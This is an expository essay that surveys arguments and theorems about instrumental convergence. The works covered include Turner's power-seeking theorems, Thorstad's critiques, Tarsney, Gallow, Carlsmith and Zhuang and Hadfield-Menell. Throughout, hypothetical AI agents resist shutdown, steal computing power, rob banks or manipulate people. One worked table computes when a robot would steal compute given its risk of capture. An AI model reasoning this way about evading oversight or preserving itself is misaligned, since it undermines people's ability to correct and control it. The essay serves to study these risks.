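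An agent has an instrumental reason to improve its cognition only when the benefits outweigh what it must give up to do so. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge itself, and that information has no instrumental value if it could never change a decision. An organism can also stop needing some of its cognitive ability. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

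Omohundro and Bostrom also disagree about money pumps. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to remove every irrationality that doesn't take too many resources to fix, whereas Bostrom, like Bales, doubts that this is always worth the effort. Bostrom does think self-improvement would be enormously valuable in one situation, when an agent has fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

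### Resources

The chess robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro argues that this would lead it to break into computers and rob banks. Bostrom extends the argument to the whole universe. With mature technology, an agent could use matter and energy for almost any goal, and a single self-reproducing probe could begin settling many galaxies. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the universe to build defences, and computers to work out how best to use the planet. But Bostrom adds that agents without such technology, or with rivals of similar power, may not find more resources worth the investment.

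The investment also has to pay off in time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chess robot can give up 30 games to steal computing power, which would raise its chance of winning each later game to 90%. If people catch it, they switch it off and it wins nothing. With *n* games left, a present win rate of *p* and a probability *d* that people catch it, stealing pays when

(1 − d) × (n − 30) × 0.9 > n × p

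The table gives the highest risk of capture at which the robot would still steal.

| Games left | Robot that now wins 60% | Robot that now wins 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | never steals | never steals |
| 200 | 22% | never steals |
| 1,000 | 31% | 3% |
| no limit | 33% | 6% |

Neither robot objects to theft, but with 50 games left, both leave the computers alone even if they are sure to get away with it, because they would lose more from the missed playing time than they would gain from the extra strength. The better player has more to lose, so it steals only if it has a long future and is nearly certain to succeed. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves a related result that, under fairly weak conditions, more patient agents will sacrifice more to influence whether people press their shutdown button.

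Impatience alone may not stop an agent from expanding. Bostrom observes that an agent that cares less about the distant future also cares less about the resources it will spend then, so sending out each new space probe to gather more can still look worthwhile. A long delay between spending resources and getting the benefit is what discourages investment.

### Wanting to shut down

An agent whose final goal is to shut down has no use for survival. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building such agents. People could lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer the AI access to it in exchange for completing tasks. The AI would do the work as long as it couldn't open the safe itself. The goal would also act as a tripwire, because an AI that learned to hack would use the skill to reach the button and would then no longer be a threat.

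They think this goal avoids what they call *entrenchment*, the endless checking that Bostrom's paperclip agent does. Entrenchment arises if an agent maximises expected utility, is never completely certain of any fact, and gets utility only from having at least reached its target. A deadline may prevent it. An agent that has to make a thousand paperclips by the end of December can do nothing more about it in January, though one that was unsure of the date might carry on. An agent whose goal is to shut down can't carry on once it has succeeded. It also can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because while it is still thinking it knows that it still exists.

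So at least one simple goal gives an agent no reason to survive, though it still gives the agent other instrumental goals. Goldstein and Robinson accept that a shutdown-seeking AI might resist attempts to change its goal. It also has a reason to acquire whatever skills would open the safe, and to manipulate or frighten people into letting it shut down. They answer that people could then redesign its surroundings and try again, for example by responding to misbehaviour with a *slow* shutdown. This would leave the AI barely running and unable to speed up the process, so doing its job would be the quicker way to shut down.

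That answer is reasonable if the misbehaviour is mild, like the disturbing pictures in their example, but a more capable agent could choose something much worse to get people's attention. They also mention an AI that regards every copy of itself as part of itself. Such an AI might try to destroy the whole world to make sure all of it has stopped, so power can be useful even to an agent with no wish to go on existing.

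### Wanting money and robbing banks

The chess robot robs banks and Thorstad would not, although both could use the money. He separates three claims that arguments about power-seeking tend to run together:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
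- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The first claim doesn't establish the second, because it is about goals taken one at a time. An agent with several goals may turn down something that would help with one of them, as Thorstad's scruples lead him to turn down the bank. The second claim doesn't establish the third, because an agent can pursue something in moderation. Thorstad, for example, pursues money in the sense that he hopes his employer will pay him every month.

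Omohundro could skip these distinctions because his robot has a single goal, and nothing in its utility function counts against theft or murder. His remedy was to add "prosocial terms" to real systems' utility functions and to back them with laws and enforcement. Thorstad's scruples are terms of this kind. Omohundro and Thorstad could agree about both the robot and the philosopher, and disagree only about which one future AI systems will resemble.

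Thorstad mainly criticizes the argument in Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). In outline, the argument is that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable price and will have strong incentives to do so. Agents that pursue their designers' intended objectives will be much harder to build than *misaligned* agents that still look attractive to use. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways, and their power-seeking will grow until humanity is fully disempowered, which will be an existential catastrophe.

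Carlsmith readily supports the first of Thorstad's claims. He calls power useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", because an agent with more options is more likely to have a good one among them. He also cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or for finding the other team. The hiders learned to block the entrances to their room, the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away first. The world was very simple, and it is unclear how much planning the AIs did, but they learned to take control of useful objects without being rewarded for it.

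Carlsmith's best reply on the second claim is that it covers only agents that plan, understand their situation, and already pursue problematic objectives in ways their designers didn't intend, not intelligent agents in general. He notes that good objectives can specify which kinds of power-seeking are acceptable, and Thorstad's objectives presumably do. This restriction makes the claim more plausible, but the claim is also modest, because it is only that such an agent would seek power in *some* physically possible circumstances, which may never arise. Carlsmith also describes a misaligned system that doesn't seek power, an electricity controller that is supposed to supply two towns but supplies only one of them in certain storms. It may do serious harm, but it doesn't hack into other computers or resist when people take away its control of the grid.

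Thorstad also argues that an agent would have to be severely misaligned to disempower humanity. A system that slightly overvalued people's drinking green tea would be misaligned but would threaten nobody. A dangerous agent would have to care far too little about people's control over their own future, or care so much about something else that what it could gain would outweigh that control. He doubts that errors in training will go that far. Researchers have trained an agent to open chests with keys and found that it collected keys and ignored the chests, but that agent was very simple. When Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence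 of what it would do as an agent able to carry the plan out. As Häggström argued about the Go program, an agent can understand a moral consideration without being moved by it.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the best defence of the third claim in *Instrumental convergence*, part of the supplement to their 2025 book. They expect a superintelligence built with current methods to have a great many strange preferences, and they expect that "today's humans being happy and alive and free" would not be the best way to satisfy any of them. If any of these preferences is open-ended, the superintelligence can always use more resources. People are also a danger to it, because they might shut it down or build a rival superintelligence with which it would have to share the universe. It would have reason to act quickly and to avoid relying on anyone else's decisions, because slow plans and other people's choices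 leave more room for things to go wrong.

This explains why an agent might want all the power there is instead of only some, which the usefulness of power alone doesn't explain. It also explains why indifference to people would be enough, without hostility. But it assumes that the agent *is* indifferent, or nearly so. Yudkowsky and Soares say that these strategies help with "almost any goal", and they accept that a superintelligence that deeply cares about humans is possible, though they don't expect developers who are racing one another to build it. Their disagreement with Thorstad is therefore mainly about what training will produce, and more evidence that power is useful won't settle it.

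### More resources than what?

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the claim that power helps with almost any goal is less secure than it looks. The claim assumes that acquiring resources *promotes* an agent's goals. An act seems to promote a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Doing nothing won't work as the baseline. Suppose a job applicant will get the job only if he does nothing after applying. Doing nothing promotes his goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin finds similar problems with other baselines and concludes that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative.

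A claim that an agent has a reason to do something can easily frighten people if it leaves out the alternative. For example, whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he eats people than if he eats poison. So he has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but this needn't worry anyone unless he has nothing else to eat.

Sharadin thinks the argument for convergence works the same way. Almost any agent would do better with extreme resources than with none, but agents rarely face that choice, and people could make it rarer by guaranteeing every agent a moderate income. He thinks it is false that almost any agent would do better with extreme resources than with moderate ones, which is the claim that would be dangerous if true. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now will do as well with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle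 class will do better without the million.

Sharadin is right that the comparison with moderate resources is the one that matters, since a rational agent considers all its options, not just the worst one. The gum example is less convincing against an expected utility maximiser. With a million dollars, it could pay someone to wait at a second shop in case the first had run out, which would make success very slightly more likely. He suspects that such reasons are very weak even where they exist, which seems to me the better objection. Like the chess robot with few games left, an agent with only a weak reason to gather resources will leave them alone if getting them takes much time or carries much risk. This objection doesn't help with open-ended goals, such as winning as many games as possible, for which a vast amount of extra computing power could be very useful.

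### Managing instrumental goals

In *Instrumental goals in advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2025) accepts that advanced systems will have instrumental goals and proposes that people manage them instead of trying to eliminate them as failures. In a revised version, *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, he bases this on Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity*, which is the necessity something has because a given end requires it. For example, a house requires bricks and beams, though having them doesn't mean that a house must be built. In the same way, if developers reward a system for long-range planning and then use it where resources are scarce, it may need to acquire resources even though nobody gave it that goal.

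Fourie allows that other instrumental goals arise by accident, when training data, a user's request and the surrounding infrastructure combine in ways nobody foresaw. He compares this to Aristotle's example of a man who goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. He argues that engineers can't remove either kind of goal as they would fix a bug, because the non-accidental goals follow from what they built the system to do, and nobody can anticipate every accidental one.

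"Necessity" is too strong a word for most of these goals. Nobody can build a house without materials, but a robot can deliver coffee and let its owner switch it off afterwards. Survival and resources usually improve an agent's chances, by an amount that depends on how far ahead it plans, what it risks and how well it would do without them. People can change some of these factors, which supports Fourie's practical proposal to limit what systems can do, so that the effective ways of reaching a goal are also acceptable ones, and to shorten the period over which they plan. A chess robot with 50 games left has no desire to steal computers. But it also can't take on a project that needs a thousand games to produce a benefit, and long projects are a large part of what developers want agents for.

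## What the power-seeking theorems prove

A robot at a junction can turn left and shut down for good, or turn right and then stay in the kitchen, the library or the garage. Nobody knows the robot's goal, so suppose each of the four outcomes has an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so turning right is better than shutting down three times in four.

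Turning right is also worth more on average. Shutdown has an expected reward of 1/2, while the best of the three rooms has an expected reward of 3/4, because the highest of *n* such random numbers averages *n*/(*n* + 1). All of this follows from there being more outcomes on the right, even if the robot has no wish to survive.

Several researchers have tried to turn this kind of counting into general theorems about power. Critics mostly accept the mathematics but question what it implies about real AI systems.

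### A formula for power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, model the agent's world as a *Markov decision process*. This has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for where each action leads. The agent always knows which state it is in, and each state gives it a reward. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much it cares about later rewards, and an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. An optimal agent always acts so as to get the most discounted reward. They define the power of an agent in state *s* as

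POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from *s*, given its reward function R, and E averages over the reward functions it might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in *s* and can no longer affect that reward. The factor in front turns the total into something like a reward per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

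Once the robot has turned right, its best plan is to go to its favourite room and stay. If that room gives a reward of *m* per step, the discounted total is γm + γ²m + γ³m + … = mγ/(1 − γ). The factor in front cancels everything except *m*, which averages 3/4, so the robot's power is 3/4. In the shutdown state the same calculation gives 1/2. The robot still has some power when it is off because the formula measures how well things can turn out by the robot's own goals, and some possible goals favour being off.

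The formula also assumes that the agent finds the best course of action. Turner and colleagues point out that there is always some way for a person to pick the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that the person has the power to win. They therefore suggest a version for limited agents, based on the best policy the agent knows. In a maze with five final outcomes and uniform random rewards, an agent that wanders at random has a power of 1/2. Just by learning its way around, it raises its power to 3/4 once it can find three of the outcomes, and to 5/6 once it can find all five.

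### What "most reward functions" means

The one-in-four figure depends on how the rewards are distributed, so Turner and colleagues avoid assuming a particular distribution. They start from any reward function and *permute* it, assigning the same rewards to the states in every possible order. If the robot's four outcomes have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 possible orders. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and turning right is best in the other 18.

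When they say a claim holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations support the claim as oppose it. So "most" can mean as little as half. This definition also gives every permutation the same weight, although they note that some may be more likely in practice.

The proof relies on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the kitchen makes the kitchen best, so the robot should turn right. Two different reward functions are still different after the swap, so each permutation that favours left is matched with its own permutation that favours right, and those that favour left can never be a majority.

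This works whenever the possible futures on one side include a relabelled copy of the possible futures on the other. Turner and colleagues prove two main results about such cases:

- **States with more options have more power.** If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state gives at least as much power under most distributions of rewards.
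- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the world that the agent can't reach in any other way, and one part includes a relabelled copy of the other. Entering the larger part is then optimal at least as often, for most reward functions.

Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, but Turner and colleagues need less symmetry for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. They prove that such agents tend not to settle in any one state if they could settle in others. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, so these agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

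The agent's patience affects its choice here, as it did for the chess robot. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next state, so if rewards are independent, it is equally likely to turn left or right at the junction.

The second result can also favour caution. Turner and colleagues apply it to a robot crossing a room with a vase, and conclude that optimal agents tend not to break the vase straight away, because the robot can break an intact vase later but can't restore a broken one. The coffee robot broke the vase because its goal covered only coffee. A robot with random rewards for every state of the room, including those where the vase is broken, usually does better by keeping both options open.

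Seeking power is not always optimal, either. In another of their examples, one path leads to a position from which the agent can reach three outcomes, and a second path leads to a position from which it can reach only two of those three. Its power is 3/4 in the first position and 2/3 in the second. But two-thirds of the time, the agent's favourite outcome is one of the two it can reach from either position, and then going through the more powerful position is a detour.

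Turner and colleagues warn that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Real agents rarely see the whole state of the world, and training rarely makes them optimal.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It assumes only that people could *retarget* the agent, that is, change what it does by changing some input, such as the reward function used in training. Suppose that for every setting of that input that leads the agent to choose shutdown, three permuted settings lead it to choose something else, with no overlap between the groups of three. Then at least three times as many settings lead away from shutdown as towards it.

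This covers many kinds of decision-makers. If Pac-Man can die, eat an apple or eat a cherry, an agent that maximises utility stays alive under four of the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to those outcomes. An agent that ignores its utilities and picks an outcome at random also "tends to seek power" in this sense, because two of the three outcomes involve staying alive. An agent that always chooses death, whatever its utilities, does not tend to seek power.

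The random agent shows that an agent can satisfy the theorem without wanting power or anything else. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, since people want methods that can teach an agent many different tasks. That is plausible, but being able to point a system at many targets doesn't mean pointing it at a random one. They also note that a trained agent need not pursue the reward it was trained on, so a result about reward functions may not apply to the agent's goals.

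Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, examine which reward functions are consistent with an agent's training. Suppose a trained agent faces a new situation in which it can either shut down or move to a state where it can stay indefinitely. If neither state affected its rewards in training, then for any reward function that fits the training data, swapping the rewards of these two states gives another that fits equally well.

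The swap favours staying on because the agent can collect the reward for staying repeatedly but the reward for shutdown only once. If γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 in total.

| Reward for shutdown | Reward per step for staying | Value of staying | Agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 | shutdown |
| 1 | 20 | 200 | staying |
| 3 | 5 | 50 | staying |
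| 5 | 3 | 30 | staying |

Swapping the rewards in the first row changes the agent's preference, as the second row shows, but swapping those in the third row doesn't. So every reward function that fits the training data and favours shutdown has a partner that fits equally well and favours staying, while some that favour staying have no partner that favours shutdown. This result holds only if γ is high enough, and it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce each of the reward functions that fit.

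### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

An agent could avoid shutdown without taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they don't prove it. Thorstad distinguishes wanting some power from wanting enough to disempower humanity. He considers two ways to support the conjecture and rejects both.

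The claim that agents will seek power can mean two things. One is that agents will take resources to keep their options open. But an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe to keep them. The other is that agents will seek power as the theorems' formula defines it. Having more power in that sense just means being better placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

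Tarsney gives an example in which one person's power doesn't reduce anyone else's. Some friends who all like mushrooms and green peppers are ordering a pizza. If any of them suggested something else, the others would defer, so each has complete power over the toppings. If they wanted different toppings and refused to defer, one of them could be sure of getting her way only if the others couldn't stop her. So whether gaining power requires disempowering others depends on how much the agents' goals conflict.

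Turner and colleagues concede much of this, writing that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power tends to disempower other agents. Their narrower conclusion about shutdown would still matter if it held for real systems, since people would want to be able to turn off a system that misbehaved.

### Counting sheep

Thorstad next objects that replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland" can reverse the result. Dreamland is a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, its possible futures include relabelled copies of everything available elsewhere, so by the same theorem, going there is optimal for most reward functions.

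If Dreamland has nine resting places and lies to the left of the junction, the robot has twelve final outcomes to choose from. Its favourite is in Dreamland nine times in twelve, so it now turns left three times in four.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two options. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case people could make AI much safer by offering it a Dreamland. Or they can answer that a sophisticated agent would regard the states in Dreamland as nearly the same and value them about equally. He sympathises with the second answer, but accepting it means abandoning the counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

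The second answer is easier to defend. Whether the robot has counted 41 sheep or 42, the world outside Dreamland is the same. A robot that cares only about where the coffee ends up would treat all of Dreamland as a single outcome, much like shutdown, while the three rooms might still differ in ways it cares about. This is a reasonable description of agents that developers train to get things done in the world. But it assumes something about what the agent wants, and Turner and colleagues permuted the rewards to avoid such assumptions. Results about "most" reward functions depend on which differences the modeller counts as differences between states.

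### Values an agent could easily have had

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, so what it would do under a permutation of them doesn't directly matter. Permutations matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with the permuted values.

Thorstad illustrates this with his own values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. In 18 of the 24 permutations of these values, the best act is a crime. This is the same three-to-one majority that favoured turning right, but it doesn't mean that Thorstad had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the majority without making him any more dangerous. He thinks an AI system with decent training data and some capacity for moral learning would likewise be unlikely to end up with an arbitrary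 permutation of good values.

Krakovna and Kramar's result is a partial reply, because they permute only the rewards that training leaves undetermined. It would be a full reply if training were equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the data. But people who have never had a chance to blackmail anyone usually refuse when they get one, because what they learned elsewhere carries over. If what an AI system learns in training carries over in the same way, some of the permutations that fit its training data are much more likely than others.

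Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but say it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. So the theorems are most useful as a warning against assuming that an agent will accept shutdown by default. If it does, something about its training or situation has to explain why.

### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney reads the criticisms in Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, as showing that convergence lacks support, not as evidence against it. He tries to supply more general support. The existing theorems assume that agents add up rewards over time and that their world has a particular structure. Tarsney assumes only a finite decision tree, with at least three possible final outcomes, and an agent that maximises expected utility.

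A *random agent* gets its utilities from a process that favours no outcome and rules out no assignment of utilities, as in Tarsney's definition of convergence. A *lottery* assigns a probability to each final outcome, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney makes "wider" precise in four ways.

| Situation A gives more power than situation B if… | How likely a random agent is to choose A over B |
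|---|---|
| **Inclusion:** A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | more likely than not |
| **Interiority:** A offers every lottery that B offers, and every slight variation on each of them | certain (probability 1) |
| **Permuted inclusion:** A offers a relabelled copy of every lottery in B, and more | at least as likely as not |
| **Permuted interiority:** A offers such a copy, and every slight variation on each lottery in it | more likely than not |

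With inclusion, the agent can't lose by choosing A, but it may not gain, since its favourite lottery may be available in both situations. With interiority, it always gains, because whatever lottery it would have chosen in B, A offers one with a slightly higher chance of an outcome it prefers. So it will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get from B to A.

Permuted inclusion resembles the relabelled copies in Turner and colleagues' theorems. Tarsney shows with an example that having more power in this sense may not make a random agent any more likely to choose it:

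| Choice | Chance of outcome 1 | Chance of outcome 2 | Chance of outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, the first of which is the same as the lottery above it but with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped. So going down gives more power. But an agent will go up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it has the opposite preference, and the two preferences are equally likely.

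Tarsney uses inclusion to defend the claim about survival. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it faces a single lottery. A surviving agent can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has others to choose from. The argument for free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power may come close to giving interiority if they help with whatever the agent wants. Tarsney admits that these arguments are idealised, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then neither inclusion nor interiority holds.

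### Powers that no one can rank

Tarsney proves that no single measure of power can rank every pair of situations and predict which one a random agent would probably choose. An example with three outcomes is enough to show why.

Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent can have either a veto or a boost. The veto lets it rule out one outcome, and the other two then have a probability of 1/2 each. The boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

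| Agent's utilities | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The first agent likes two of the three outcomes and mainly wants to avoid the third, so it takes the veto. The second agent likes only one outcome, so it takes the boost.

One process could almost always produce agents very like the first, and another could almost always produce agents very like the second. Both could treat all the outcomes alike and still leave some chance of any other range of utilities, so both would produce random agents in Tarsney's sense. Yet the veto would be almost certain under the first process, and the boost under the second. Any measure that ranked one above the other would therefore mislead us about one of the processes.

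We can resolve the difficulty if we know more about the agent's utilities. By the same arithmetic, the veto is better whenever the middle outcome is more than a third of the way from the worst outcome to the best. If the three utilities are independent and uniform, the probability of this is 2/3. But then the prediction depends partly on what we know about the agent's goals, and the convergence thesis was supposed to hold without that knowledge.

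### Nearly absolute power

The difficulty matters less when an agent has a chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no situation has a higher expected utility than having absolute power. Real agents will never have that much power, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

An agent that would accept absolute power if given it might still not try to get it, especially if its prospects are already good. Suppose a successful bid for absolute power brings about the agent's best outcome, worth 1, and a failed bid brings about its worst, worth 0. If the agent can expect 0.9 by carrying on as normal, it should make the bid only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it can expect only 0.2, a chance of just over 20% is enough.

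Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be a better guide to the behavior of agents that could plausibly overpower everyone else. It may be of little use for predicting an agent's behavior in a world with many strong rivals, where a bid for power is risky and rules out other things the agent might want, such as a quiet life.

Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power in itself. If an agent could have an arbitrarily strong aversion to an act, nobody can be certain that it will perform the act, so no instrumental goal is absolutely convergent. He thinks the weaker results may still hold, because an agent we know nothing about seems as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it. But developers can train a system to be averse to it, and if they succeed, attraction and aversion are no longer equally likely. Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems' goals are anything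 like random, and he leaves open how hard it will be to align those systems. He points out, though, that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

### Why Gallow finds no bias towards survival

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from random desires but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He assumes that before we know anything about the agent, our estimate of how much it likes a world is the same for every possible world. He also assumes that the true value is equally likely to be above or below that estimate by any given amount, and that how much the agent likes one world is independent of how much it likes another.

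Given these assumptions, an agent facing a one-off choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either, even when the choice is between living and dying. When there are more than two acts, or when one choice leads to others, Gallow finds three biases.

**Leaving less to chance.** An act with a certain result is worth whatever that result is worth, which may be a great deal or very little. An act that could lead to any of four worlds is worth an average of four random values, which is usually closer to the middle, and middling options seldom come first among three or more. If the agent's desires follow identical normal distributions with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an act has a standard deviation of

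σ × √(Σ P(W)²)

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. For an act with a certain result this is σ, and for one that leads to four worlds with equal probability it is σ/2. The bias can be mild. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the probabilities of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Suppose an agent is offered one prize a day for five days and can take only one. Taking the first prize is best only if it is better than the other four. If the agent's desires for the prizes are independent and identically distributed, then four times in five it will wait on the first day and keep its later choices open.

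**Preserving its desires.** Suppose an agent can keep its present desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. Keeping its desires lets it choose between two worlds, while changing them leaves only one. If its desires for the three worlds are independent and identically distributed, it will keep its present desires with probability two-thirds. This supports Bostrom's claim about goal preservation, at least in simple cases.

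Survival isn't on the list. Gallow explains why with a game of Russian roulette. The agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives the round, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so the bias towards having more choices makes an agent with random desires *more* likely, other things being equal, to play than to take the safe option.

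Tarsney's argument for survival assumed that a surviving agent can get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing. Gallow doesn't assume this. In his model, the robot sitting idle and the robot being crushed are different outcomes, and a robot with random desires may prefer the second. Surviving therefore makes the robot better off on average only if it leaves more outcomes open than dying does. It does at the junction, so Gallow's second bias gives the same answer there as Turner and colleagues' theorem. Tarsney's assumption is more natural for an agent that cares only about results in the outside world, such as whether the coffee arrives, while Gallow's model allows for an agent that also cares how it behaves or what happens to it.

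A commenter on Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that comparing plans two at a time is the wrong test. An agent might have 100 possible final outcomes, 90 of which it can reach only if it improves its technology first. In any pair, each outcome is equally likely to be the better one. But there is a 90% chance that the agent's favourite of all 100 requires the improved technology, in which case its best plan begins with getting it.

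Earlier in the same exchange, Gallow had said that two biases work against each other when an agent can gain power early. More plans may begin with gaining power, but their results are often less predictable, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. A little unpredictability can make a large difference. Suppose each of the 90 plans led to one of three separate worlds with equal probability, while the other ten had certain results. If the agent's desires were normally distributed, its best plan would be roughly as likely to be one of the ten as one of the 90.

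Gallow is just as cautious about what the biases he identifies mean for people. Removing humans might preserve an agent's future choices, because humans could cut them short, but it might also leave the agent with fewer choices, because other agents force decisions on it. And even if a random agent were more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, it might be unlikely to do either. Similarly, people who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

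## How maximising one goal displaces other values

The theorems about power concern what an agent can get and don't settle how it divides what it has. An agent with several values has to decide how to divide its time, money and materials among them. It may devote everything to one value, even though it still cares about the others.

### What the objective leaves out

Values that the objective leaves out are most at risk. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) observed that a system that controls *n* variables, but whose objective depends on only *k* of them, will often push the others to extremes. This is bad if people care about one of those other variables. For a driverless taxi that minimises travel time, they include comfort and fuel use.

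Russell wrote "often", and extremes aren't certain for at least two reasons. Stuart Armstrong points out in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* that the outcome might be different if the agent only has to bring its variables to ordinary values. A factory that has to make about as many widgets as last year can probably do so in the usual way. Armstrong makes an exception for an agent that must hit its target with as little *variance* as possible, because it has a reason to control anything that might disturb production.

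*AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that an agent is likely to choose extreme settings only if it knows its environment perfectly. Extreme settings take an agent into conditions it has never seen, where its own goal may suffer too. This risk might restrain a taxi that had never driven at 200 kilometres an hour, but perhaps only until it had tested the road at that speed. Such caution also protects only what the objective covers, which here is the journey time and not whether the passenger feels sick.

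Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, made Russell's observation precise. Their model assumes the following:

- People care about *L* attributes of the world and always prefer more of each.
- Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them.
- Each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall.
- A robot's objective rises with some of these attributes, but fewer than *L*, and ignores the others.
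- The robot goes on until it has raised its objective as far as it will go.

If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so it wouldn't have settled.

This may not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a recommender system shows how losses can build up. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can total at most 100. In the version below, the system's objective covers only revenue and engagement, no attribute can fall below zero, and the starting values are invented.

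| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Designers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Because the amounts are squared, each further unit of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last. At the start, giving up one unit of diversity frees 13 units of the budget, while raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses only 3, so the designers gain. Past the midpoint they lose more than they gain, but an engineer who watched only the system's score would see progress throughout.

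The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which such losses have no limit. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must make its state either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The robot will then eventually push people's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the designers include, as long as they leave out at least one. The designers in the table lose only a limited amount because diversity and well-being can't go below zero.

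The condition fails if people would always trade one attribute for another at the same rate, however little of either remained. For example, if paperclips and flowers cost the same and people valued them equally, a robot that turned every garden into paperclips would not harm them.

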